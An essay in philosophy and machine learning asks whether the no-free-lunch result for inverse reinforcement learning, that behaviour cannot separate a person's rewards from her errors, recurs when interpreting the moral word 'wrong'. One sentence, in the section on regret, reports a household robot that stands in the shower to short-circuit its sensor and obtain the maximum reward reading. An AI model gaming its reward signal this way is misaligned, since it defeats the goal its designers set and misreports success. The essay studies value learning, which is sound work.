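# Does the gap between rationality and reward in inverse reinforcement learning return when we interpret the word "right"?

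## The question and how to tell whether it has been answered

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Radical interpretation is the problem, in the philosophy of language and mind, of working out what a person means, believes and desires from facts described without reference to meanings or mental states. Interpreters in both fields can get stuck in ways that look similar.

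Suppose two interpreters are trying to understand the same woman. The first watches her choices. She buys a lottery ticket every Friday, and he tries to work out what she wants. She may enjoy the draw itself, she may want money and badly overestimate her odds, or she may buy the ticket out of habit and want nothing from it. The second listens to her moral talk. She says it is wrong to break a promise, even when breaking it would leave more people happy, and he tries to work out which property of acts "wrong" refers to when she uses it. It may be a property that broken promises have, in which case she is correct. Or it may be the failure to produce as much happiness as possible, in which case she is mistaken about promises. Each interpreter has to infer both her target and her accuracy from one body of evidence, and he can change his view of one to suit his view of the other. The question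 is whether the two problems are alike in any deeper way.

We can treat "right" and "wrong" together from here on. An act is permissible, or right in the weak sense, when it is not wrong, so settling what one word refers to also settles what the other refers to.

### Inferring wants from choices

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a numerical ranking of outcomes or actions, and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. The result is a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation, including situations that never come up. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, or a sample of the behaviour it produces, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

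The woman's policy includes what she would do if the price doubled or if someone showed her the odds, as well as what she does on Fridays. If she would stop buying once she saw the odds, that seems to favour the view that she wanted money and misjudged her chances. But an interpreter who thinks she enjoys the draw can reply that knowing the odds would spoil her fun, so his explanation fits the policy too.

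How much this matters depends on what the reward function is for. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on AI safety, distinguishes two uses. One is to imitate people, which can at best match their performance. The other, "ambitious" value learning, is to learn a function that captures what people care about, so that a machine can pursue it more capably than they do. Only the ambitious system needs to sort people's choices into successes and mistakes. A reply under the essay identifies this as the main difficulty, because doing better than people requires a good model of the mistakes they make. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann give a no-free-lunch theorem which implies that such a model cannot be learned from behaviour alone.

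### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

The reference of a word is the thing or property that the word is about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces modern doubts about reference to W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a translator among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The translator can observe only when the speaker assents to the word and when he dissents. Both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" fit every observation, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an attached part of it, such as an ear. To decide between them, she might point at the ear, then at the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the phrase she takes for "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a yes would fit both translations.

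Donald Davidson gave his interpreter the larger task of building a theory that states the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. She knows which sentences he holds true, but he holds them true partly because of what they mean and partly because of what he believes. In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe the risk of a circle, in which she needs his beliefs to find his meanings and his meanings to find his beliefs. Davidson avoided it by holding one of the two steady with the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should make the speaker as intelligible and rational as she can.

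Charity does not always settle what a speaker means. If someone calls emeralds "blue", he may mean green and see the emeralds correctly, or he may mean blue and have a false belief about emeralds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that nothing in the world favours either reading, and that the interpreter may choose one and keep to it. The lottery ticket example is similar, because the target and the error can change together without changing the observed behaviour. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson used analogies with decision theory to suggest what kind of theory an interpreter needs.

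David Lewis allowed far more evidence. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974) he supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, along with his history and the causal dependences among those facts. The task is to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?", not to describe a job for anyone to do.

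Six principles constrain Lewis's answer, and two of them matter most here. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. The other is Lewis's version of charity, that Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, except for errors that his evidence and training would lead a sensible person to make. This principle already uses the word "ought", and Lewis admitted that the interpreter can only go by her own opinion of what Karl ought to think. He asked whether she would do better to go by an opinion she does not hold.

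### Two ways of failing to find an answer

An answer is underdetermined when the evidence doesn't settle which of several answers is true. A question is indeterminate when it has no single true answer. A historian whose archive has burned down faces only underdetermination, because there is still a fact about what happened.

Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had shown only underdetermination. Every scientific theory goes beyond its data, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that even the whole truth about nature is compatible with rival translations, so no fact makes one of them the correct one. His reply depends heavily on his physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix whatever facts there are, and on his restriction of the relevant physical facts to observable behaviour. Davidson accepted that rival interpretations can survive but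 thought this harmless, comparing them to Fahrenheit and centigrade, which give different numbers for the same real temperature.

Lewis also conceded some indeterminacy. The truth conditions of whole sentences may leave open how to assign meanings to their parts, and where no interpretation satisfies every constraint, different compromises may be equally good. But he did not accept that two interpretations could ascribe different beliefs and desires and both fit all the constraints perfectly. A proof that they could would convince him only that some constraint was missing. He labels this belief "Credo" and offers no argument for it. On this view, when the constraints leave reference unsettled, an interpreter should look for a missing one, and a standard of good reasoning is one obvious candidate.

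### Utilitas and Kantopia

The test case for moral words comes from Horgan and Timmons's *Troubles on moral twin earth* (1992). As Levy explains in *Moore on Twin Earth*, they were targeting Richard Boyd's defence of moral realism, which relies on a causal theory of reference. They imagined a planet where the use of moral words is causally regulated by a different property from the one that regulates ours, and claimed that, intuitively, its inhabitants would still be disagreeing with us.

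J. Robert G. Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, describes two communities. The citizens of Utilitas blame people for taking an option that yields less pleasure than another they could have taken. The citizens of Kantopia blame people for acting in ways that they could not will as a general law. Citizens of both have a concept, W, that is linked to blame in the same way. Judging that an act is W makes them blame the person who did it, unless there is an excuse, and judging that it is not W makes them withhold blame. A Kantopian thinks that it is W to kill one innocent person to save many, and a citizen of Utilitas thinks that it is not, so they seem to disagree. If they do, W must stand for the same property in both communities, even though they apply it to different acts.

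Williams draws two ideas out of the case. A conceptual role is a pattern in the causes and effects of using a concept, such as W's tie to blame. Referential stability is a thesis about what such a role secures. Let R be the role and P the property of being morally wrong:

Necessarily, if an agent has a concept W that plays role R, then W refers to P.

For concreteness, Williams supposes that P is the property of violating the categorical imperative, Kant's requirement that one act only on principles one could will as universal law. The Kantopians' moral theory is then largely true, while the citizens of Utilitas are thinking about the same property but are mistaken about it. The choice of Kant doesn't matter. A utilitarian can substitute another property, and someone who ties "wrong" to deliberation more than to blame can substitute another role.

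Not everyone thinks that speakers in these cases disagree. In an example from *Moral Kombat*, a paper on the argument, Sonya calls policies that promote gender inequality wrong and Kano, from another world, says they are not. If their words refer to different properties, she has asserted one thing and he has denied another, so the dispute is only apparent. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) reports that several critics recommend accepting this. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend their argument against Jorn Sonderholm, who had tried to debunk the intuitions behind it. Williams assumes stability and leaves its defence to others. He says that readers who reject stability may use his argument in reverse, against any theory of content that implies it. Those readers still face the interpreter's problem, because if W refers to different properties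 in Utilitas and Kantopia, they must explain which property it refers to in each.

### A test for recurrence

The literature on choice and the literature on moral words share no agreed test for whether their interpreters face the same problem, so the comparison needs one of its own. The gap between what an agent wants and how well she pursues it recurs for "wrong" if three conditions hold:

1. Rival interpretations of the word fit all the data.
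2. Tie-breakers without normative content leave the rivals standing.
3. Only a normative premise removes them.

We need to fix in advance what counts as "all the data". For choices, it is the whole policy. For "wrong", it is every judgement the speaker would make using the word, together with what leads her to the judgement and what follows from it. We could also include her internal mechanisms, as Lewis's programme can. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contrasts that programme with the behaviourist ones of Davidson and others. Including internal mechanisms makes the test harder, since a gap that closes when we look inside the speaker's head would be less serious than one that stays open. Chalmers also remarks that theories on which a concept's use fixes its content suit abstract concepts fairly well but often leave many indeterminacies.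 So it would not be very surprising if the first condition held for "wrong".

A normative premise is a claim about what someone ought to choose, believe or feel, or about what counts as reasoning well. A preference for the simpler interpretation is a tie-breaker without normative content, at least on its face. The third condition includes the word "only" because a moral premise doesn't show a gap if a plain fact could have replaced it. The condition can also fail in a worse way, if no premise, normative or otherwise, rules out the rivals. Then there is no further constraint to find, and the reference of "wrong" is indeterminate.

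Recurrence is not bad news by itself. Much depends on the premise that does the work, since anyone can get rid of rivals by decree. The leading candidate here is Williams's theory, on which the correct interpretation of a speaker is the one that makes her most responsive to reasons. A premise of this sort counts as principled if it meets four requirements:

- It has independent support, meaning grounds for accepting it other than the referent it delivers.
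- It yields one referent. A premise that cuts twenty candidates to three has narrowed the gap and left it open.
- It does not assume the answer. "Interpret people so that their word 'wrong' refers to violating the categorical imperative" gives a unique result every time, and is worthless as an explanation of why the word refers to that.
- An interpreter who does not already know the answer can use it.

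The fourth requirement goes beyond what Lewis wanted. He was looking for the constraints that make an interpretation correct, and said plainly that he was not concerned with a practical method of finding anything out. By his standard, a premise could be true, and could fix what "wrong" refers to, even if the second interpreter had no way to apply it. The fourth requirement rules out such a premise, but it does not require the method to be fast or efficient. *What is ambitious value learning?* allows hopelessly impractical schemes, with unlimited computation and questions to a human, provided that they would in theory produce a result. The interpreter of "wrong" may likewise take as long as he needs and ask the woman whatever he wants, but he may not begin with a list of which acts are wrong.

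## What the no-free-lunch result proves about behaviour and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an interpreter cannot tell what the woman wants even if he knows her whole policy and how her environment responds to everything she might do. At that point he has nothing left to learn from watching her. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. It gives a very short proof that every reward function fits every policy, and a longer argument that preferring simple explanations does not help.

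### Planners and compatible rewards

The environment consists of states, the actions available in them, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A policy π picks one action for each state. Real people's choices depend on their past and vary from day to day, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state can include the whole history so far, and that the setting can imitate random choice.

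A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents all of the woman's rationality, biases and errors. It covers every possible reward function, so it specifies what she would do if she wanted money and what she would do if she wanted to be poor. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π when p(R) = π, and such a pair is called a decomposition. The interpreter is looking for the decomposition that is true of her.

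Theorem 1 has two parts:

1. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
2. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner for which p(R) = π for every reward function R. The second part restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce π. So a policy places no restriction on the reward function and almost none on the planner. For example, the woman who buys a lottery ticket every Friday may want above all to lose money, if her planner returns that policy whatever her reward function is.

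Something that ignores its input may well not be a planner, but that is a view about what counts as planning, and the interpreter did not get it from the policy. Excluding such cases would also still leave many absurd decompositions.

### Three degenerate decompositions and the sign flip

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions that fit any policy perfectly and are absurd as accounts of a person.

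- The indifferent planner with zero reward. The planner returns π for every input, and the reward is 0 everywhere. She wants nothing and acts by fixed habit.
- The greedy planner with the reward "do what you did". The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, so the planner returns π. She wants only to do the things she does, and never fails.
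- The anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is now −1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other. She hates everything she does and always does what she hates most.

The anti-greedy case is an instance of a more general trick. Define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that treats each reward function the way p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

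(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Every decomposition that fits the policy, including the true one, therefore has a counterpart that reverses every want and fits equally well. If the woman wants to be healthy and is a little weak-willed, her behaviour also fits a woman who wants to be ill and is very bad at pursuing that goal.

### Cake, salad and a hundred choices

Suppose that someone chooses between cake and salad many times and takes the cake 88% of the time. A standard model in inverse reinforcement learning is the noisy chooser, who usually takes what she values more but sometimes slips. Her probability of taking the cake is

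P(cake) = e^(β × value of cake) / (e^(β × value of cake) + e^(β × value of salad)).

The exponent β measures how closely her choices follow her values. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the better option. If β is 2 and she values cake at 1 and salad at 0, then P(cake) = e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88.

Now let β be −2, so that the chooser is anti-rational and tends to take what she values less. Let her value cake at 0 and salad at 1. Then P(cake) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 1 / 1.135, which is again about 0.88. The two probabilities are exactly equal, because multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by e⁻² gives the second.

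An interpreter who watches 100 choices, 88 of cake and 12 of salad, can update his opinion by Bayes's rule, which multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the evidence. Both accounts give this exact sequence of choices a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the ratio is 1 and his odds stay the same. If he began at 99 to 1 in favour of the noisy chooser, he ends at 99 to 1. The same evidence favours either account over the hypothesis that she tosses a fair coin by a factor of roughly 150 trillion.

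*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the same theorem, concludes that if two accounts of an agent's preferences predict the same behaviour, their relative probability never changes. It compares them with two theories of gravity: general relativity, and a theory that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No data could separate these theories, but anyone who wants predictions can use either one. For someone building a machine to give the woman what she prefers, the choice of account matters, because the machine would serve cake under one and salad under the other.

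Other accounts also fit the 88%. She may value nothing and have a habit of taking cake seven or eight times in nine. "Do what you did" also has a noisy counterpart. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it always gives a perfect fit. Here, the rewards are −0.13 for cake and −2.13 for salad. When β is 1, this gap of 2 predicts that she takes cake 88% of the time.

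*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows why this happens in models of comparison between two options. If the chooser has no default tendency towards either option, the choices reveal only the product of the exponent and the gap in value. A gap of 1 with an exponent of 2 looks the same as a gap of 2 with an exponent of 1. Xing requires the exponent to be zero or more, which excludes the anti-rational chooser by assumption. Response times can separate some of the remaining combinations. In an experiment that Xing reanalyses, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, and their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. But response times are evidence about the size of the gap, and the noisy and anti-rational models have gaps of the same size in opposite directions, so response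 times seem unlikely to tell them apart.

### Ambiguities that more environments can remove

Researchers knew long before 2017 that behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the known problems into two kinds, both of which arise even when the agent is perfectly rational.

Amin and Singh call one kind of ambiguity representational. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change which behaviour is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore represent the same wants as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A constant reward also makes every policy optimal, so no experiment can rule out that the agent wants nothing. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right reward only when the agent does want something.

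The other kind of ambiguity is experimental, and arises when an environment never presents a choice on which two reward functions would lead to different behaviour. If the woman's only options are cake and salad, we cannot learn where fruit falls in her ranking. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely vary how actions lead to outcomes needs only a small number of environments to remove this ambiguity completely. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a similar result for a kind of noisy chooser. We can recover her reward up to a constant if we observe her under two different rates of discounting the future, or in environments that differ enough.

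These results depend on knowing the planner. Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent, and Cao and colleagues assume a particular form of noise. An interpreter who ran the same experiments but assumed the negative of either planner would recover the negative of the reward with equal confidence.

We can check this by adding fruit to the menu. The noisy chooser values cake at 1, fruit at 0.5 and salad at 0, and the anti-rational chooser values cake at 0, fruit at 0.5 and salad at 1. With exponents of 2 and −2, both take cake about 67% of the time, fruit 24% and salad 9%. They would also agree on any other menu, because they have the same policy.

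Ambiguity is often harmless in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an interpreter may not need a unique reward function, since all the plausible candidates might lead to the same outcome. If he only wants to know which policy is best for the woman, any candidate with the same best policy will do. Measuring reward in cents instead of dollars doesn't change the best policy, but negating the reward function reverses the ranking of policies.

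### How much a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a machine has to act on the woman's behalf without knowing her reward function. The regret of its policy is how much less total reward it earns, by her true reward function, than the best possible policy would have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). Everitt and colleagues studied machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise treat human behaviour as a corrupted version of the behaviour that would be best for the human.

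The proof again pairs any reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M be the highest total that any policy can earn under R, m the lowest, and v the total that the machine's policy earns. The machine's regret under R is M − v. Under −R, the best achievable total is −m and the machine earns −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible policy under R, so at least one of them must be at least half of M − m. If we choose R to make M − m as large as possible, every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum possible regret.

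In the cake example, let the preferred dish be worth 1 and the other 0. A machine that always serves cake has a regret of 0 or 1 per meal. If it tosses a coin each time, its expected regret is ½ whichever dish she prefers, and no policy can guarantee less.

This bound concerns the worst case over all reward functions, so it does not show that any particular guess is likely to be a bad one. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible then the observed reward has effectively no connection with the true one. In the published NeurIPS (2018) reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, one reviewer objected that this part added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and urged more emphasis on the paper's argument about simplicity. The reviewer seems right, because an interpreter who allows every planner and every reward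 has assumed nothing and so should not be expected to learn much.

### Why simplicity does not single out the sensible answer

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. We can make this preference precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability, typically halving it for each additional bit.

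The hope is that absurd decompositions will turn out to be long-winded. Armstrong and Mindermann show that they are not. Take the simplest decomposition that fits the policy, whatever it is, and suppose that its shortest program has K bits. We can extend this program as follows:

1. Apply the planner to the reward function, which produces the policy π.
2. Build a degenerate decomposition out of π. For the indifferent planner, write a function that ignores its input and returns π, and attach a reward of zero. For the greedy planner, write a reward function that checks whether an action is the one π prescribes, and attach a search for the highest reward. For the anti-greedy planner, do the same and negate both parts.

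Each of these steps takes only a few instructions. If together they add at most c bits, all three degenerate decompositions have a complexity of at most K + c, within c bits of the minimum. The same reasoning applies to the sign flip, because negating the planner and the reward a second time restores the original decomposition. A decomposition and its negated version therefore differ in complexity by at most c bits.

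The proof is relative to a choice of programming language. In a contrived language, the symbol "0" might stand for the sensible decomposition, and everything else might take millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which the steps above add at most c bits, and call a language reasonable if c is intuitively low. They admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

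The size of c matters more than the word "comparable" suggests. The reviewer who questioned the regret bound also asked for an upper limit on the corresponding constant in an earlier draft. If each extra bit of complexity halves a decomposition's probability, a difference of 10 bits makes the simpler one about a thousand times as probable, and the theorem allows such a difference if c is 10. The theorem therefore limits how strongly simplicity can favour either the true reward or its negative, but it doesn't show that simplicity favours neither.

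A small preference of this kind gives the interpreter no evidence about the woman in the cake example, because it depends on whether we describe people using values or costs. With values, the anti-rational chooser has an exponent of −2, and the minus sign makes her formula slightly longer. If we give each dish a cost instead, the ordinary chooser, who avoids costs, needs the minus sign and the anti-rational chooser does not.

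Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise slow programs. They sketch a proof that the indifferent planner still does well, and that the greedy and anti-greedy planners do too if a planner may read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't rule out a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't rule out a greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex also fails, because we can divide the states into two groups, explain the agent's behaviour in one by habit and in the other by a desire to act as she does, and adjust the division until the complexities roughly match.

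### What remains a conjecture

None of this shows that the sensible decomposition is more complex than the degenerate ones. It could be the simplest of all, with the degenerate ones a few bits more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible one is considerably more complex, and they give three informal arguments for this.

A sensible decomposition contains a lot of detail about human error. For example, looking at the last digits of their social security numbers changes how much people will pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. A full account of someone's planner has to specify how strong this effect is for her and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the degenerate decompositions, by contrast, the amount of error is the same at every step.

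They also argue that this detail goes beyond the policy, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about it. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

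The weak point in the argument is the step from "complex" to "more complex than the alternatives". Human behaviour is enormously complicated, so any program that reproduces it will be long. If people pursue goals with a particular set of faults, the shortest program for their behaviour might represent those goals and faults. The sensible decomposition would then be complex but still the simplest one available. We haven't found it, but that is weak evidence against this possibility, since nobody has written a complete account of a person's behaviour in any other way either.

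*Preferences and biases, the information argument* later tries to put the case more simply. It argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her full policy, so an interpreter needs something besides the policy to work them out. This is plausible, since the policy shows that the woman pays more for better chocolate and after seeing a high number, without labelling the second a mistake. But the argument works only if that label is hard to compute from the policy, which is the point in dispute.

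If the conjecture is false, a simplicity prior might favour the sensible decomposition, but by at most c bits over its mirror image and over each of the three degenerate decompositions. How reassuring that is depends on the size of c, which nobody has calculated.

### Normative assumptions

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the interpreter lacks normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. He cannot get these from observation alone. One such assumption is that people usually choose what they value more. It makes the exponent in the cake example positive, which rules out the anti-rational chooser but not the woman who eats cake out of habit.

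A survey alone could not establish even those of these assumptions that do not sound normative, such as the assumption that few people want to be poor. The survey would only record more behaviour, namely what people say when asked, and a decomposition has to explain their answers along with everything else they do. For example, an anti-rational respondent who wants to mislead us will fail, and so will tell us the truth about what she wants.

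Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot derive a conclusion about what ought to be from premises about what is. Behaviour plays the part of "is" and the reward function plays the part of "ought". They also put it in terms of probability. To calculate how likely a policy is given a reward function, we have to average over planners, weighting each by how probable it is:

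P(π | R) = the sum, over all planners p, of P(π | R, p) × P(p).

Without the weights P(p) the sum has no value, and the policy does not supply them.

The comparison with Hume is a little loose, because what a woman wants is a fact about her, even if she ought not to want it. The planner is the normative part, since dividing her choices into successes and mistakes requires a standard for how one should choose, given what one wants. A psychologist might hope to replace that standard with facts about her brain. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for something like this in another appendix, where we can tell from the program inside a poker player whether she is playing for money or to please her opponent, provided we already know what the program's variables stand for.

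Yet people constantly judge one another's wants and failings, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human interpreters as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Methods that try to learn a person's biases along with her preferences also need such assumptions. For example, if two friends watch the woman take cake 88 times in 100 and agree that she likes it, they have both assumed that she isn't trying to get the salad.

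## Putting the interpretation of "wrong" into the same form

The two friends who agree that the woman likes cake would probably also agree about what she means by "wrong". To see whether they need the same kind of assumption in both cases, we have to describe moral talk in the terms that Armstrong and Mindermann use for choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* uses a policy, a reward function and a planner, and each has a fairly natural counterpart in moral talk.

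### Judgements, referents and error profiles

The speaker's pattern of judgements, J, plays the role of the policy. It gives her verdict, "wrong" or "not wrong", on every act she might consider. The property P that her word "wrong" refers to plays the role of the reward function. Her verdict on an act is correct if she calls it "wrong" and it has P, or calls it "not wrong" and it lacks P.

We can replace the planner with an error profile, e, a function that takes a property and returns the judgements we should expect from the speaker if "wrong" referred to that property. If she never makes a moral mistake, e returns "wrong" for exactly the acts that have the property. Otherwise, e also reflects her carelessness, prejudices and bad moral theories.

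An interpretation is then a pair (e, P), and it fits the speaker when e(P) = J. Theorem 1 carries over:

1. For every property P and every pattern of judgements J, there is an error profile e such that e(P) = J.
2. For every error profile e and every pattern J that e can produce, there is a property P such that e(P) = J.

The proof is as trivial as it was for planners. For the first part, let e return J for every property. The second part only restates what it means for e to be able to produce J.

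A speaker with this profile would give the same verdicts whatever "wrong" referred to, so one might object that she isn't making mistakes about P. But a profile that does respond to the property works equally well. Let D be the set of acts on which J gives the wrong verdict if the word refers to P. Let e judge correctly outside D and incorrectly inside it, whatever property it receives. Given P, e returns J, and given a property that applies to different acts, it returns different verdicts. This speaker keeps track of whatever her word refers to but misjudges the acts in D, which is roughly how we think of an ordinary person with a few prejudices.

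The two problems do not match exactly. A planner specifies what the woman would do if she wanted something else, which is easier to imagine than what a speaker would judge if her word referred to something else. If the stability thesis is true, a word with the same role could not refer to anything else. We can still ask what an interpreter should expect of her on each hypothesis, and the first part of the theorem requires only the value of e for the property he is considering. Another difference is that rewards come in degrees, while an act either has a property or lacks it, so the harmless choice between dollars and cents has no obvious counterpart here.

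The correspondence is an inference from comparing the two literatures. Williams does not discuss reward learning, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss what moral words refer to. No paper that draws the correspondence has turned up, though two works come close. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses inverse reinforcement learning for people whose values depend on the concepts they use to understand a situation, and argues that a machine must match a person's concepts before it can match her values. The paper is about how she represents a situation, not what her moral words refer to.

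*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* is closer. It proposes a single procedure for attributing values to a brain and working out what the brain's concepts refer to. The procedure assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the brain. It looks for a decision algorithm that mirrors the brain's causal structure, compresses its behaviour well and maximises charity. The essay includes charity from the start but does not connect it with the no-free-lunch result.

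### Ten acts in Utilitas

Consider a citizen of Utilitas, where people blame one another for choosing less pleasure than they could have produced. She gives her verdict on ten acts, and an interpreter considers four properties that "wrong" might refer to:

- U, failing to maximise pleasure.
- K, violating the categorical imperative.
- not-K, not violating the categorical imperative.
- L, being on the list of acts that she condemned.

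We can stipulate which acts have which properties. Each of the last four columns of the table shows what she would say about each act if the word referred to that column's property and she made no mistakes.

| Act | Her verdict | U | K | not-K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing one innocent person to save many | not wrong | not wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| Telling a lie that comforts everyone | not wrong | not wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
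| Keeping a promise when breaking it would give more pleasure | wrong | wrong | not wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Robbing a neighbour | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong | wrong |
| Poisoning a well | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong | wrong |
| Borrowing money with no intention of repaying it | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong | wrong |
| Beating a servant | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong | wrong |
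| Rescuing a drowning child | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| Nursing a sick friend | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| Sharing a good harvest | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| Verdicts matched | | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

We have not restricted error profiles yet, and each of the four properties has one that yields her ten verdicts exactly. If the word refers to U or L, she is right every time. If it refers to K, she is mistaken only about the three acts where obeying a rule against killing, lying or breaking promises would reduce pleasure. If it refers to not-K, she is right about those three and mistaken about the other seven. If the interpreter could assume that she makes few mistakes, he would drop not-K and prefer U or L to K.

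The degenerate decompositions of the previous section all reappear. The greedy planner, who wants only to do what she does, becomes a speaker whose word "wrong" refers to the list L and who cannot misapply it, because her condemning an act puts it on the list. If we asked her about an eleventh act and she condemned it, that would rule out a list that stops at ten, but not a list of every act she would ever condemn.

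The counterpart of the indifferent planner is a speaker whose word "wrong" refers to nothing. She says it when she hears of a robbery, as someone might say "bless you" after a sneeze. Williams assumes that there is a property of wrongness, but the speaker's ten verdicts do not establish that the property exists, let alone that her word refers to it.

The sign flip also carries over. Define the negative of an error profile by (−e)(P) = e(not-P). Then, if e(P) = J,

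(−e)(not-P) = e(not-not-P) = e(P) = J.

Every interpretation that fits therefore has a mirror image that fits equally well. Suppose that Kant was right about wrongness, so that not-K is the property of being permissible. In the mirror image of the K reading, "wrong" then means "permissible". On this reading, she says that robbery is permissible and that rescuing a drowning child is not, and she is mistaken about seven acts out of ten. The mirror image of the L reading makes her mistaken about all ten, like the anti-greedy planner who always does what she hates most.

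These rivals differ from the ones that made Quine doubt whether words have determinate referents. A native who says "gavagai" is right whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud separates two families of argument for indeterminacy. One comes from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein and relies on sentences that nobody could use. For example, "+" might stand for a function that agrees with addition for ordinary numbers but gives 5 for numbers too large for anyone to write down. The other, associated with Hilary Putnam, changes what individual words refer to without changing the truth conditions of any sentence.

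U and a list that stops at ten acts resemble the two readings of "+", since they agree on the verdicts she has given and diverge beyond them. U and K belong to neither family. They disagree about sentences she has already uttered, and both remain possible only because she might be mistaken. So the interpreter of "wrong" is more like the observer of cake and salad than like Quine's translator.

### Whether more of her talk removes the rivals

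So far the interpreter has only a list of verdicts, but people use "wrong" to do more than sort acts. Calling an act wrong leads people to blame whoever did it and to avoid doing it themselves. They also argue about their verdicts, explain them and sometimes take them back. All of this counts as data under the test in the first section.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes theories that say what a mental state represents depends on its causes from theories that say it depends on its effects. In Utilitas, lost pleasure causes the judgement that an act is wrong, so a theory of the first kind favours U. Blame is one of the judgement's effects, so it matters to theories of the second kind. Chalmers remarks that looking to causes works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Wrongness seems at least as abstract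 as democracy, so it would be rash to settle for U because of what causes the judgement.

The same one-line proof still works when we add the new data. Let J* be the enlarged pattern, which includes her feelings, decisions, explanations and retractions as well as her verdicts. For any property P, there is an enlarged error profile that takes P to J*. The extra data therefore cannot rule out any property, but it can rule out particular pairs of a property and an error profile, and it can make the surviving pairs look strange.

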